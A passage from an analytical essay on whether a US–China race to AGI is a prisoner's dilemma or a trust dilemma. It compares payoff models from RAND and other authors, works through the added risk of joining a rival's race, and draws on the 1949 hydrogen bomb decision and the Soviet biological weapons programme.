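| Both keep to the baseline | 60 | 60 |
| This country accelerates alone | 66 | 51 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 35 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 34 | 19 |

If c is 10, a country gets 66 rather than 60 by accelerating against a cautious rival, and 50 rather than 34 by accelerating against a hasty one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries accelerate and get 50 each, although each would get 60 if both kept to the baseline pace. If c is 25, accelerating alone brings 51 instead of 60, so neither country wants to accelerate if the other does not. But each still prefers to accelerate if the other does, which makes it a trust dilemma.

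Abraham and colleagues assume that B is positive, so the runner-up still benefits from AGI. A government that fears subjugation would give B a negative value. If B is −100, the gain before counting the danger rises from 16 to 40, and the countries are back in a prisoner's dilemma even when c is 25. Fear of coming second therefore makes restraint harder in this model, as supporters of racing say.

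The model also assumes that the prize and the danger are independent, which its authors list as a limitation. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two increase together. If more powerful AI doubles both A − B and c, the dilemma remains the same kind as before. Supporters of racing therefore can't establish that it is the dominant strategy just by showing that AGI would be enormously powerful. They also have to show that the danger grows more slowly than the prize.

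Abraham and colleagues subtract the same risk term, c, whether one country accelerates or both do, but they acknowledge that two racers might be more dangerous than one. If so, c would affect the decision even against a rival that was already racing, and joining the race might no longer be the best response.

### What repeated choices add

Governments can change course as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also consider a game that continues until AGI arrives. Each country could follow a grim trigger rule, keeping to the baseline pace until the other accelerates and then accelerating permanently.

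If c is 10, a country that breaks away expects 66 if AGI arrives before the rival reacts and 50 if it doesn't, compared with 60 if it continues to cooperate. Leaving aside what the countries gain from AI in the meantime, breaking away is the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that first round is above 62.5 percent. The threat of a rival's response can therefore sustain restraint even when the same choice, made only once, would be a prisoner's dilemma.

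The countries' earnings before AGI arrives make cooperation easier if mutual restraint brings better returns than a mutual race, but harder if accelerating alone is much more profitable. The threat of retaliation also works only if each side can detect that the other has accelerated. If a rival takes two years to notice, AGI might arrive before it responds.

Root (2026), also writing for RAND, is less optimistic about repetition in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root begins with a single choice by the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. Adding AGI-based "wonder weapons", repeated play or preemptive strikes makes the competition worse. Cooperation might become possible once Root includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the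 spread of AGI to others. Repetition alone therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, because the result also depends on what the countries can do to each other between rounds.

### Whether restraint means that nobody builds

In Abraham and colleagues' model, one country develops AGI even if both hold back, so each still has an even chance of coming second. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post by a philosophy teacher, assumes instead that nobody builds superintelligence if both sides pause.

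A mutual pause is then worth 0. If one country builds alone, it loses control with probability q and suffers a loss D. Otherwise it wins and gains W. Pausing is better for it if qD is greater than (1 − q)W, or equivalently if q is greater than W ÷ (W + D). This threshold is 50 percent if D equals W. It is 10 percent if D is nine times W, which the author considers conservative, and 1 percent if D is 99 times W. Above the threshold, the race is a trust dilemma.

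The harm from losing the race doesn't appear in this formula, because a country can't lose to a rival that has stopped. But in Abraham and colleagues' model, accelerating always becomes more attractive as coming second gets worse. An adviser therefore has to ask whether restraint would delay AGI or prevent anyone from building it. If it would only delay AGI, some country will still come second, and the fear of being that country remains a reason to race.

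The post is a response to Hunter Ash, an opponent of restraint, who argued that the danger of AGI would have to be far above 50 percent to make an agreement possible. Ash reasoned that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but a country that has held back from AGI has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds one in secret. The formula shows that a 50 percent threshold applies only to someone who thinks winning is as good as losing control is bad. The formula doesn't resolve the worry about secrecy, because it assumes the rival has paused.

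A reader of the post objected that W could be as large as D or larger, since the winner might control vast resources for a very long time. A government that wanted such control would accept a high risk of losing control of the AI. For a state that races only out of fear, W is close to zero as long as the rival pauses, so even a small risk of losing control would make it prefer a pause. This helps explain why Katzke and Futerman, who assume that states want security above all, conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. But even a fearful state might value winning somewhat, because domination would protect it if the rival later ended its pause.

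*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be much worse than losing the race, but treats a pause as temporary, so one state still builds superintelligence first. In the model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In a winner-takes-all version, a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C.

The formulas give two thresholds for C when two states are equally capable and fairly sure how to build superintelligence. If C is below about 1.6, racing is the dominant strategy. Between about 1.6 and 8.9, the states face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each should pause even if the other races.

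A clear lead changes this. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both sides adopt the same policy, and C is 2. Whatever the other state does, the leader does best to pause, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind does best to race, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Roussel and colleagues call this situation subversion. An American government with a large lead might therefore want a pause while China still wanted to race.

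Roussel and colleagues based the 15 percent figure partly on large surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of extremely bad outcomes. The assumption that a pause removes all the risk is harder to defend. If a pause left a 5 percent risk, racing would add only 10 percentage points, and C would have to be larger for pausing to be worthwhile.

### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's four tables

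Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs directly instead of calculating them from probabilities. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing describe and revise it three times. The table shows one state's payoffs at each stage, and the other state's are symmetrical.

| | The case for racing | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding cooperation and deterrence |
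|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| This state races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The risks of catastrophe lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes a race more regrettable but doesn't change what either side should do, because 1 is still better than 0. The value of racing alone then falls from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate the loser. Finally, the value of mutual restraint rises from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence can reduce the dangers of AI, and cooperation may also make war less likely.

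Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that, after the second revision, racing "is no longer the dominant strategy". This is true only if a dominant strategy has to be strictly better in every case. If the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should still race. The case against racing therefore depends on the later claims that cooperation makes restraint more valuable and that a state's own racing makes its rival more likely to race.

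Their arguments could support a larger change at an earlier stage. A state racing alone can also lose control of its AI, provoke an attack or fall under a dictator, yet its payoff stays at 4 when the risks are counted. Subtracting 1 for these dangers and 1 for doubts about domination would reduce it to 2. Mutual restraint would still be worth 3, so the states would face a trust dilemma even before the benefits of cooperation were counted. This case is easier to defend because it doesn't require a treaty to make restraint more valuable.

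Doubts about domination should also affect the last row. If the winner probably can't dominate the loser, coming second is less bad than before, so its payoff should rise above 0. If it rose to 1, a state would gain nothing by joining a rival's race.

The increase from 3 to 5 needs separate evidence. Two states that don't race may carry on without any agreement, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believed the United States and China were doing in 2025. The payoff of 5 describes a world in which the states also work together to reduce the dangers of AI, so an adviser can use it only if that cooperation is available.

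### The cells in Katzke and Futerman's table

Katzke and Futerman also assign their payoffs directly. They give each state 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect by developing superintelligence. If only one cooperates, they print "2,0" when the state choosing the row cooperates and "0,2" when it defects.

By the usual convention, the payoff to the state choosing the row comes first. On this reading, a state that cooperates gets 10 rather than 0 if the other cooperates, and 2 rather than 1 if the other defects. Cooperation would then be the dominant strategy, and there would be no dilemma. This contradicts the accompanying explanation that if one side defects, the other does better to defect as well.

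The numbers match the text if the payoff of the state choosing the column comes first. A state that defects alone then gets 2, and a state that cooperates alone gets 0. Each state does better by cooperating if its rival cooperates (10 rather than 2) and by defecting if its rival defects (1 rather than 0), which makes the game a trust dilemma. The order is probably a slip and doesn't affect the argument in the text, but anyone who copies the table and reads it in the usual way, with the row state's payoff first, will conclude that a state should cooperate even with a rival that is racing.

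### Who chooses the numbers

The payoffs in these tables do not come from experiments. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say readers should focus mainly on the order of the numbers. The order is enough to tell a prisoner's dilemma from a trust dilemma, but a state in a trust dilemma also has to decide how confident it must be that its rival will cooperate, and that depends on how far apart the payoffs are.

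With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final numbers, a state does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will too is more than one in three. With Katzke and Futerman's numbers, corrected to match their text, the chance only has to be more than one in nine. Both tables describe a trust dilemma, but a government that put the chance at 20 percent would do better to race according to the first table and to hold back according to the second.

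Experts disagree about whether some entries are gains or losses. Kreps argues, in a collection written with colleagues, that a faster race makes war less likely. If that is right, the effect of racing on the risk of war is a gain rather than a loss. Participants in the exercises run by Predd and colleagues also disagreed about whether moving first would be an advantage.

Rival governments may also disagree about the danger. In Abraham and colleagues' example, suppose the United States thinks c is 25 and China thinks it is 10. China accelerates whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer mutual restraint, which it values at 60, but it accelerates because China does and ends up with 35 by its own estimate. A race can therefore start even when AI is dangerous enough to justify restraint, if one government underestimates the danger. Convincing China of the danger would help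 the United States more here than gaining a larger lead.

Payoff tables are still useful despite these weaknesses. To fill one in, someone who says that racing is inevitable has to state how much a country would gain by racing against a rival that held back. The table also shows which estimates would change the decision, although the estimates themselves have to come from elsewhere.

### Leaders, companies and citizens

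All these models treat a state as a single person with one set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues list this among their model's limitations. A US president faces an election within four years and belongs to a party that wants to keep power, so a policy with quick benefits and distant risks may suit the government better than the country.

Leaders may also have personal reasons to hurry. A reader of *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that fast progress could decide whether an individual decision-maker dies of old age or lives almost indefinitely. A 75-year-old leader might not survive a 15-year delay, while a 20-year-old citizen could wait and still benefit. The post's author replied that most government leaders don't yet think about life extension when they make these decisions, though heads of AI companies might.

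Differences like these can turn one dilemma into another. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to both leaders and citizens, but racing alone is worth 4 to a leader who expects to control the winning system and only 2 to everyone else. If the other payoffs stay at 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone, the leader faces a prisoner's dilemma and the citizens face a trust dilemma. The leader could then honestly call racing the dominant strategy while pursuing a policy that was bad for the country.

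Companies can have the same problem. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the market is large enough, the firms race even though they would expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. A government that sees its companies racing therefore can't conclude that they consider AGI worth the risk, let alone that it is worth the risk for the country.

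Surveys suggest that many citizens want more caution. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until developers can show that it is safe and controllable. That figure doesn't measure what they would want if China went ahead anyway. An adviser who uses public opinion to fill in the table would have to ask people about each outcome separately, including the one in which only the rival races.

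## Deciding what to do if the rival will race regardless

If the rival will race to AGI whatever the state does, holding back won't prevent most of the danger of a race. Joining would at least make the rival less likely to finish first and dominate everyone else. Suppose that joining raises the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 33 percent but cuts the chance that the state is subjugated from 35 to 20 percent. The state then accepts 3 more percentage points of catastrophe risk to remove 15 points of subjugation risk, which would be a good trade even if a catastrophe were four times as bad as subjugation.

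The claim that a rival will race regardless is probably the best argument for racing, because someone can accept it and still agree that a race is bad for everybody. In a particularly stark version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a state that comes second has no control over the AI that decides its future, so even a small chance of controlling its own AI is an improvement. Waiting also gives the state no protection if its chance of total loss is the same whatever it does.

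Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept part of this argument, conceding that most of the risks exist once the rival is racing. They decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that the rival will race regardless. Their payoffs favour joining the race in that case, but they remain unsure, partly because extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. Their main answer is that such certainty is unrealistic. That is a fair answer to someone who claims to be certain, but a government that is 80 percent sure still has to decide whether to race.

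### What a second racer adds

The RAND model of two countries choosing between a baseline and an accelerated pace has this argument built into it. Abraham and colleagues use the same shared cost, c, whether one country races or both do, so joining a rival's race looks worthwhile whenever first place is better than second.

Now add an extra cost, d, that the country bears when it becomes the second racer. As before, A is the payoff for coming first, B is the payoff for coming second, and x is the chance that a country keeping to the baseline still beats a rival that accelerates. If the rival accelerates, the country can expect:

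- xA + (1 − x)B − c if it holds back
- 0.5A + 0.5B − c − d if it joins

Subtracting the first from the second leaves (0.5 − x)(A − B) − d, so joining is better only if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than d. Because c cancels out, the danger the rival has already created doesn't affect the choice, but the danger the country would add does.

With the earlier values of A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, joining gains the country 16 before subtracting the extra danger, d. If c is 25, the country gets 19 by holding back and 35 − d by joining. It should join if d is 5, because joining then yields 30, but hold back if d is 20, because joining would then yield only 15.

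Expressing d as a probability makes it easier to judge. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 200 for the country on this scale, a d of 16 corresponds to 8 extra percentage points of risk. A government that fears subjugation and sets B at −100 would gain 40 by joining, so it could accept up to 20 extra points of risk. In the corner-cutting model by Armstrong and his co-authors, a second careless team raised the risk of disaster from about 44 to 50 percent. Those six points correspond to a d of about 12, so both governments would join, though the first would gain little.

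Rendall and colleagues expect that officials in a race might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. Whether that would be reasonable depends on how much risk their own decision adds. If the risk would be 20% without their joining the race and 22% with it, they are deciding whether to accept the additional two percentage points.

A rival's recklessness reduces the added risk from joining the race, but it reduces the expected gain by the same proportion. Suppose the rival's race has an 80 percent chance of destroying both countries, and joining brings a separate 10 percent chance of doing so. Joining then raises the total risk only from 80 to 82 percent, because in most cases the rival would have destroyed both countries anyway. The expected loss from joining therefore falls from 20 to 4. But winning matters only in the 20 percent of cases in which the rival's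 race doesn't end in disaster, so the expected gain falls from 16 to 3.2. Holding back is better in this example whether or not the rival is reckless. The rival's recklessness favours joining only if the state could win and then stop the rival's project, or persuade it to be more careful.

Several things could make d large. A country racing alone with a comfortable lead has time to stop and test its systems, but it may skip those tests if a second racer is close behind. Joining the race may also make war more likely, since it gives the rival a motive for a preventive attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competition in autonomous weapons would raise tensions and leave less time to defuse a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that racing would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research.

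Some of the added danger falls only on the country that joins the race. If the United States races, a few people in Washington might gain control of an extremely powerful AI, which a Chinese race wouldn't by itself cause. The cost c covers only what both countries share, so the risk of a seizure of power at home belongs entirely in d.

The danger also continues after somebody builds the first AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the first system might be safe but a more powerful successor might not be, and that a country might prevent misuse for years and then fail. Two countries that keep racing would face these risks again with every generation of AI.

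For the United States, d may be larger than for China, because the leading country has the most influence on how fast both go. For either country, d is small if the rival is already taking every safety shortcut it can, or if both countries' systems have the same flaw and would fail together. It could be negative if the country that joins the race is more careful, finishes first and can then restrain the other. A country that is very far behind may also add little danger by racing, but its low d isn't a good reason to race, because it has little chance of winning.

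Nobody has measured d, and the answer can depend on what we assume about it. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing adds risk even when the rival races. This is why pausing can be the better choice against a racing rival in their model but never in the RAND model.

### How sure of the rival a state has to be

An adviser is rarely certain what a rival will do. Let q now be the chance that the rival races, and assume that the state's own choice doesn't change it.

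Let q be the probability that the rival races. With the payoffs in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final table, a state can expect 5(1 − q) if it holds back and 3(1 − q) + q if it races. Holding back is therefore better if q is below two-thirds.

In the RAND model, accelerating gains the country 16 whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, the country also loses c, because accelerating creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. If the rival races, the country loses only d. Holding back is therefore better if the expected loss from the added danger, (1 − q)c + qd, is greater than 16, where q is the probability that the rival races. With c at 25 and d at 0, as in the original model, that means 25(1 − q) > 16, so q has to be below 0.36.

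The thresholds come from comparing two mistakes: racing against a rival that would have held back, and holding back against a rival that races. The table shows how much a state loses from each. For Katzke and Futerman, it uses the payoffs corrected to match their text.

| | Cost of racing if the rival holds back | Cost of holding back if the rival races | Holding back is better if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|
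| Katzke and Futerman | 8 | 1 | 89% |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, final table | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| RAND model, c = 25, d = 0 | 9 | 16 | 36% |
| RAND model, c = 25, d = 10 | 9 | 6 | 60% |
| RAND model, c = 25, d = 20 | 9 | none | any value |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's threshold is higher than the RAND model's partly because they value mutual restraint more highly. In the RAND model, two countries that keep to the baseline are still competing, and one of them will come second. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum valued mutual restraint at 4 instead of 5, their threshold would fall to 50 percent.

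The two models also differ on what a country gains by joining the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a mutual race is so dangerous that joining one is only slightly better than letting the rival win. In the RAND model, joining improves a country's chances of coming first at no extra risk, so staying out is a serious mistake. Adding a d of 10 removes most of this difference and raises the threshold to 60 percent.

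A government that thinks its rival is 50 percent likely to race should therefore race if the original RAND payoffs are right, and hold back if either of the other two sets is right. More intelligence about the rival would help, but so would better estimates of d and of how bad it would be to come second.

### The hydrogen bomb decision

The United States faced a similar choice in 1949. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, and several American scientists and politicians responded by calling for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to ignite a much larger fusion explosion, and its designers can make it more powerful by adding fuel.

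The General Advisory Committee (1949), a panel of scientists chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, advised the Atomic Energy Commission against an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. It gave this advice even though it thought a concerted programme had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years. Six members argued that the danger to mankind far outweighed any military advantage, because a bomb of unlimited power might become a weapon of genocide. The other two who took part, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, condemned the bomb as strongly but also wanted to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test by a country that broke the pledge.

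Both groups considered what would happen if the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. The six wrote that "our undertaking it will not prove a deterrent to them". All eight thought the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate. In the terms of the RAND model, they believed A − B was small, because a country with plenty of atomic bombs would lose little by getting the hydrogen bomb second. They also recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and supported research on boosting, which uses a small amount of fusion fuel to make an atomic bomb more efficient.

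*Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949) reported to President Truman that the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed about developing the bomb. Three opposed development. The other two, Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss, wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build the bomb if the talks failed and the military agreed. Dean objected that a public renunciation would "grant to the USSR a potential monopoly". Henry Smyth, one of the three opponents, argued that the government could more easily reverse a decision to wait than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

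Truman decided to go ahead. The Truman Library's *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) records that on January 31 he directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. According to Holloway, in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets*, the bomb's advocates won by arguing that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. These were the main tests that followed:

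| Date | Country | Device | Approximate yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1, 1952 | United States | Mike, the first full hydrogen explosion | 10 megatons |
| August 12, 1953 | Soviet Union | "Layer Cake", partly powered by fusion | 0.4 megatons |
| March 1, 1954 | United States | Bravo, easily adapted for aircraft | 15 megatons |
| November 22, 1955 | Soviet Union | First Soviet bomb comparable in design to Mike | Over 1 megaton |

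The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, later thought that American restraint would have achieved nothing. Gorelik (2020), in *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story*, quotes his 1989 judgement that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, would not have given up the weapon under any circumstances. Sakharov thought they would have seen an American pause as a trick, or as stupidity or weakness to exploit at once. The timing of the Soviet work supports him. The American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* dates the start of his research group to June 1948, about a year and a half before Truman's decision. An adviser in 1949 could reasonably have put q close to 1.

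The United States may not have needed to start work on a hydrogen bomb at once, even if the Soviet Union was going to build one regardless. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, York considers what might have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had carried on. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have caused little harm, because the United States would already have had a 0.5-megaton ordinary atomic bomb, which it tested in 1952. The Americans would have detected the Soviet explosion immediately, seen that it was partly thermonuclear and begun a crash programme of their own. With better computers and the results of the boosting research, they would probably have tested a full hydrogen bomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

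In the worst case that York considered plausible, the Soviet Union would still have tested its own hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The United States would then have been between two months ahead and five months behind. That gap would have mattered little, because a country needs much longer to turn a first test into a large arsenal, and the United States had the greater capacity to produce weapons. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* also describes a more likely outcome, in which the Soviet test came only in 1957 or 1958 because no American success had spurred it on.

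Russian records published later support much of this. Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that a Soviet committee discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that the government ordered work on two designs that February. A month after Mike, Beria demanded every effort to complete the Layer Cake. Bravo convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design for a much larger bomb existed, and they found the key idea in March and April 1954. Holloway writes that they learned nothing of interest from Mike's fallout, though York had also suggested it might have given them technical clues.

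Sakharov and York could therefore both be right. The Soviet Union would probably have built the bomb anyway, but American work sped it up, so joining the race had a downside even though the rival was already in it. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist in the American programme, gave a similar warning in 1952. Gorelik quotes his view that a public American effort would push the Soviet Union even harder towards a weapon that Americans had every reason to dread.

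York's argument holds only if coming second does little harm. If B in the RAND example were 90 instead of 20, accelerating would gain only 2. With c at 25 and d at 0, a country should then hold back unless its rival was more than 92 percent likely to race. For AGI, B might be that high if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive it. Existing nuclear arsenals would then protect the runner-up, as atomic bombs protected the United States in 1949.

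If Fearon is wrong, the comparison is much less reassuring. AGI might help to design its successor, which a hydrogen bomb can't do, so a country five months behind could fall further behind instead of catching up. A rival can also train a powerful model without running a test that foreign instruments would detect, so a state that planned to wait for proof might get it too late. One difference supports the committee, though. AGI might act against its makers' intentions, so joining the race carries a risk of losing control that the scientists of 1949 didn't have to consider.

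### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Sakharov could only guess how the Soviet Union would have responded to American restraint over the hydrogen bomb. The United States did show restraint over biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969, and the United States ended its offensive programme and destroyed its stocks. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons, opened for signature in 1972.

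The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian biotechnology enterprise, and the programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the programme existed but had little proof until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

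Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of how adversaries can restrain themselves once they recognise a common danger. But the Soviet biological weapons programme shows that one side can sign such an agreement and race anyway, especially if, like this one, it has no inspections. American restraint also did not persuade the Soviet Union that it was safe to stop. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed the Americans were also running a secret programme until he visited their old sites in 1991. This resembles Sakharov's prediction that Soviet leaders would see restraint as a trick.

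An adviser who expects a rival to race regardless can therefore cite the Soviet Union, which did so for almost two decades. Even so, the United States lost little by staying out. It still had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack, and the Soviet programme gave Moscow no way to dominate it. A renewed American programme would have added little to deterrence, while increasing the danger of accidents like the one in Sverdlovsk and creating more expertise for others to steal or sell. The gain from joining was small and d was probably larger, so holding back was the better choice even though the rival was racing.

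The clearest difference between AGI and biological weapons is how much a state gives up by holding back. Biological weapons offered little to a country that already had thousands of nuclear warheads, and banning them cost its economy almost nothing. AGI could make a country much richer as well as stronger. A state that holds back might have to delay some of the most valuable systems while a rival sells them to the rest of the world.

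Secret AGI projects may also be easier to find than secret biological weapons projects, because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant. Training a frontier model may continue to require very large numbers of chips, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider relatively easy to monitor. This could change if better algorithms let developers train powerful models with far fewer chips. Inspectors who find a data centre still can't tell from the chips alone whether its owner is racing, because the same chips can serve ordinary customers or train an AGI.

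## Judging how racing changes what the rival does

The thresholds for q, the chance that the rival races, rest on the assumption that the state's choice doesn't affect q. But rivals watch each other, and one may start racing because the other has. If so, an adviser has to count that response as a disadvantage of racing.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how two states that want only to be safe can end up in an arms race. One state arms to protect itself. Its neighbour can't be sure that the weapons are only for protection, so it arms too, and the first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Both end up spending more without becoming safer.

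Jervis thought the dilemma was worst when attacking was easier than defending and when states could not tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A state can tolerate a neighbour's weapons if it could easily repel an attack. If defensive preparations look different from offensive ones, a peaceful state can openly choose the defensive kind.

If AGI gives a decisive strategic advantage, attack becomes far easier than defence for whoever has it first. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive, the security dilemma is much milder, but only for governments that believe deterrence will survive.

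Experts disagree about whether outsiders could recognise a race. In Kreps and colleagues' collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military uses of AI are closely integrated and often work the same way. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the economy. That may be true of a secret government laboratory, but it is less true of how the United States develops AI now, with companies training general models for paying customers.

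Sarah Kreps adds that these companies follow their own timetables, which may differ from the government's. A government could therefore hold back without its rival recognizing it, because the rival would see the companies racing and assume that this was national policy. Restraint would influence the rival only if it covered the companies too.

### What a rival may conclude

A state that races to build AGI suggests to other states that AGI is worth having. A government with doubts about AGI may drop them when it sees a richer country with better experts reorganise its policy around AGI. Even secrecy can have this effect. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and urged the Soviet Union to build one.

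The rival may also infer hostile intentions. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 opens with "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said winning meant the world running on American rather than Chinese technology, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That is mostly a commercial aim, but an official in Beijing who has to plan for the worst could easily read "dominance" as hostile intent.

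Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress another mistaken conclusion, that mutual restraint is impossible. A government that believes its rival will race whatever happens sees little point in offering to hold back, and the rival then takes the lack of an offer as confirmation of its own fears.

Racing also helps the people in the rival country who already wanted to race. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just as the Action Plan came out, at which a Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but claims about a Chinese project have been used in the United States to argue for racing. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money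 to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. If the United States started a real project, Chinese companies could make the same pitch with better evidence.

### Changed payoffs and changed beliefs

Racing can change what the rival would actually gain or lose, or only what it believes it would gain or lose. If the United States races, China faces a real danger of coming second that it would not otherwise face. In a trust dilemma, that danger is enough to change China's choice.

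In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the state's behaviour can influence the rival only by changing what the rival believes. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's third table, a rival that sees the state hold back gets 3 whether it races or holds back, so the payoffs give it no reason to hold back as well. They say they are more confident that racing changes perceived incentives than that it changes real ones, and that their tables don't capture this.

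A change in beliefs alone can lead a rival to race. In their final table, each side does better to hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will race is below two-thirds. Suppose China puts that chance at 50 percent, then raises it to 80 percent after an American announcement. It switches from restraint to racing, although no payoff has changed. Or suppose the announcement persuades China that racing alone is worth 6 rather than 3. That is more than the 5 from mutual restraint, so China now believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma and races even if it fully trusts the United States to hold back.

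The distinction matters because better information can correct a false belief, but if American policy has made second place more dangerous for China, explanation won't help unless the policy changes.

### Two probabilities instead of one

An adviser can include the rival's response by replacing q with two numbers. Let r be the chance that the rival races if the state races, and h the chance that it races if the state holds back. Suppose r is 80 percent and h is 40 percent. With the payoffs in the third table (3 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone), the state can expect:

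- 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8 if it holds back
- 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 if it races

Restraint is better in this example only because racing makes the rival 40 percentage points more likely to race. If the rival's chance of racing were 40 percent in both cases, racing would score 2.2 and easily beat restraint.

For the general condition, let N be the state's payoff if neither races, U if it races alone, M if both race and L if it is left behind. Restraint is better if

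(1 − h)N + hL > (1 − r)U + rM

which is the same as

(r − h)(U − M) > (1 − h)(U − N) + h(M − L)

The left side is the expected loss from provoking the rival, which is the added chance that the rival races multiplied by how much worse a mutual race is than racing alone. The right side is what the state would gain by racing if doing so did not change the rival's behavior. In the example, the loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the gain is 0.4.

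With the third table's payoffs, the condition is that h is less than two-thirds of r. The next table keeps r at 80 percent and shows how low h has to be to meet the condition with other payoffs. The figures for Katzke and Futerman again use the payoffs corrected to match their text.

| Payoffs | Restraint is better if h is below |
|---|---|
| The case for racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct it | 20% |
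| RAND model, c = 10 | 26% |
| RAND model, c = 25 | 53% |
| Third table | 53% |
| Final table | 72% |
| Katzke and Futerman | 88% |

The top row uses the racers' own payoffs, which make racing the dominant strategy. Even so, the state does better to hold back if that cuts the chance that the rival races from 80 percent to below 20 percent. The dominance argument compares the state's options while holding the rival's choice fixed, so it leaves out the harm from provoking the rival to race.

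### What the rival has to see

The calculation requires the rival to see the state's choice and have time to respond. If both governments commit themselves secretly on the same day, neither choice can influence the other, so r equals h and the loss from provoking the rival is zero. With the third table's payoffs, the state then has no reason to hold back.

Most real cases lie in between. Suppose the rival has a 60 percent chance of racing if it doesn't notice the state's choice in time, and the original 80 or 40 percent chance if it does. If it has an even chance of noticing, r falls to 70 percent and h rises to 50 percent. Racing is now slightly better, at 1.6 against 1.5. With these numbers, restraint is better only if the rival has more than a 60 percent chance of noticing in time. A state that wants its restraint to influence others therefore has to make it easy to observe, which is difficult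 when much of the work happens inside private companies.

An adviser also has to be sure that r and h measure what the state's choice causes. Two countries might both speed up because a technical breakthrough has made AGI look close. Their policies would then move together even if neither government was responding to the other, and estimates of r and h from that record would exaggerate the value of restraint.

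### Whether China is racing to AGI

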